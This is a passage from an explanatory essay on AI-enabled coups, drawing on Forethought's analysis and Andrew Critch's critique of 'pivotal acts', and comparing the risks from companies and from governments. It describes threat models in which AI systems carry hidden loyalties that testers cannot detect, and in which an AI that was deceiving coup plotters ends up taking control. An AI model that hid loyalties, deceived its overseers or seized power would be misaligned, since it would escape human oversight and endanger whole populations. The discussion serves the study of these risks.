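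Finally, a few people could keep the best AI to themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of a model as capable as a human expert. The company's leaders could use these copies to plan a coup, hack the army's robots or secretly build an army of their own. They might need to control only a small part of the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops stayed out of the way.

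A plan to dominate other countries would deliberately create many of these conditions, because it needs one project far ahead of the rest, strict secrecy and fast military automation. Forethought instead recommends that developers share their AI's abilities with several independent groups and let outsiders check it for secret loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and avoid merging all AI development into a single project unless necessary to reduce other risks.

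Some of these precautions would hardly affect a lead. The United States could buy its robots from three suppliers without telling China anything. But giving more outsiders access to its best model would also give foreign spies more people to target.

China would have reason to care about American safeguards even after accepting a deal. If someone seized power in Washington, China would be at the mercy of a person who had never agreed to the terms.

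A coup could also make it easier for AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust an AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check, so if it had been deceiving them, they would have given it the country. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter noted that if the AI instead handed the country over as instructed, this would be some evidence that people could control AI.

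Spreading powerful AI more widely is also dangerous. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, predicts that other developers, and eventually anyone with an open model, will match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. A small group without much expertise could then disable important computer systems at a critical moment. Forethought would presumably reply that if everyone had the same abilities, others could use them to resist. Resistance works better if defenders get the AI first.

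### Should one group act alone to stop the others?

Some people think a developer should use its advantage for a "pivotal act", a single drastic step to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, breaks down their argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). They reason that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first developer makes a safe version and the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably make an unsafe one. They conclude that the first developer should destroy the other projects' hardware.

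Critch accepts both premises but not the conclusion. A developer will probably create other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential people who had doubted the danger, and they can help regulate AI, so the developer doesn't have to wait until the last minute and then do everything by itself.

He also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. A company with such a plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. They will struggle to work with other organisations and will suspect new colleagues of disloyalty. If they ever get a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can defend itself. Competitors who learn of the plan will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and will race harder.

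One of Critch's examples of a pivotal act is showing competitors a frightening new power and then bargaining with them to shut down "or else". This is very close to a coercive offer, so his objections apply to a leader that spends years preparing such an offer, even if everyone eventually accepts.

Control of chipmaking would make a pivotal act easier. Destroying a competitor's chips delays the competitor only until it can get more, but a leader that decided who got chips could refuse to replace them. Refusing to sell isn't by itself force under Critch's definition, which requires violating property or communication norms, or threatening to. But competitors would still know that their supplier wanted to close them down, and would have the same reason to race.

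Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan it. One reader replied that calling this the United Nations' job does no good if nobody can persuade the United Nations to do it, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another thought that many supporters of pivotal acts expect them to fail but think regulation is even less likely to work.

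In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many people and institutions could change the world's course through many smaller steps. This would require more coordination but involve less extreme risk. A commenter on Critch's follow-up contrasted this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that any act strong enough to work would be politically unacceptable.

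The events of 2026 partly support Critch. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of demonstration he expected, though accidental, and OpenAI now cites it when asking governments for stronger security rules. But his critics doubted that governments would act on such evidence, and a company's request doesn't show that they will.

### Would a company or a government be more dangerous?

Amodei trusts neither companies nor governments to hold this much power alone. Forethought thinks a coup could come from either, but companies and governments would start from different positions.

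| | Leaders of a company | Leaders of a government |
|---|---|---|
| What they start with | The best AI and control over how it develops | Armed forces, police and legal authority |
| Likely route to a coup | Secret loyalties in AI that other institutions buy | Open demands for obedience, perhaps in an emergency |
| Who might notice | Employees, until AI replaces them | Judges, legislators, officials and the public |
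| Who might stop them | The government | Other parts of the government, or AI that refuses illegal orders |

A government is probably the greater danger once robots do most of the fighting, because its leader would already command them. Before then, a company might be more dangerous, because it could develop AI far beyond anything it had shown the public. But the state could still send in the police, and the company's leaders would need a way to defeat them. Forethought notes that in 2025 no law required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used internally, so the state might not realise it needed to act.

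The worst arrangement would combine the two. Forethought imagines Project Prometheus, in which the US government puts all its most advanced AI development under one director, Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him and makes every later system secretly loyal to him. The armed forces test their new drones and tanks, but nobody outside the project has AI good enough to find the hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

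If two developers were at a similar level, the government could use each one's AI to inspect the other's. But this would require splitting the country's best chips between the two developers, and putting all the chips into one project might be the quickest way to get ahead of China.
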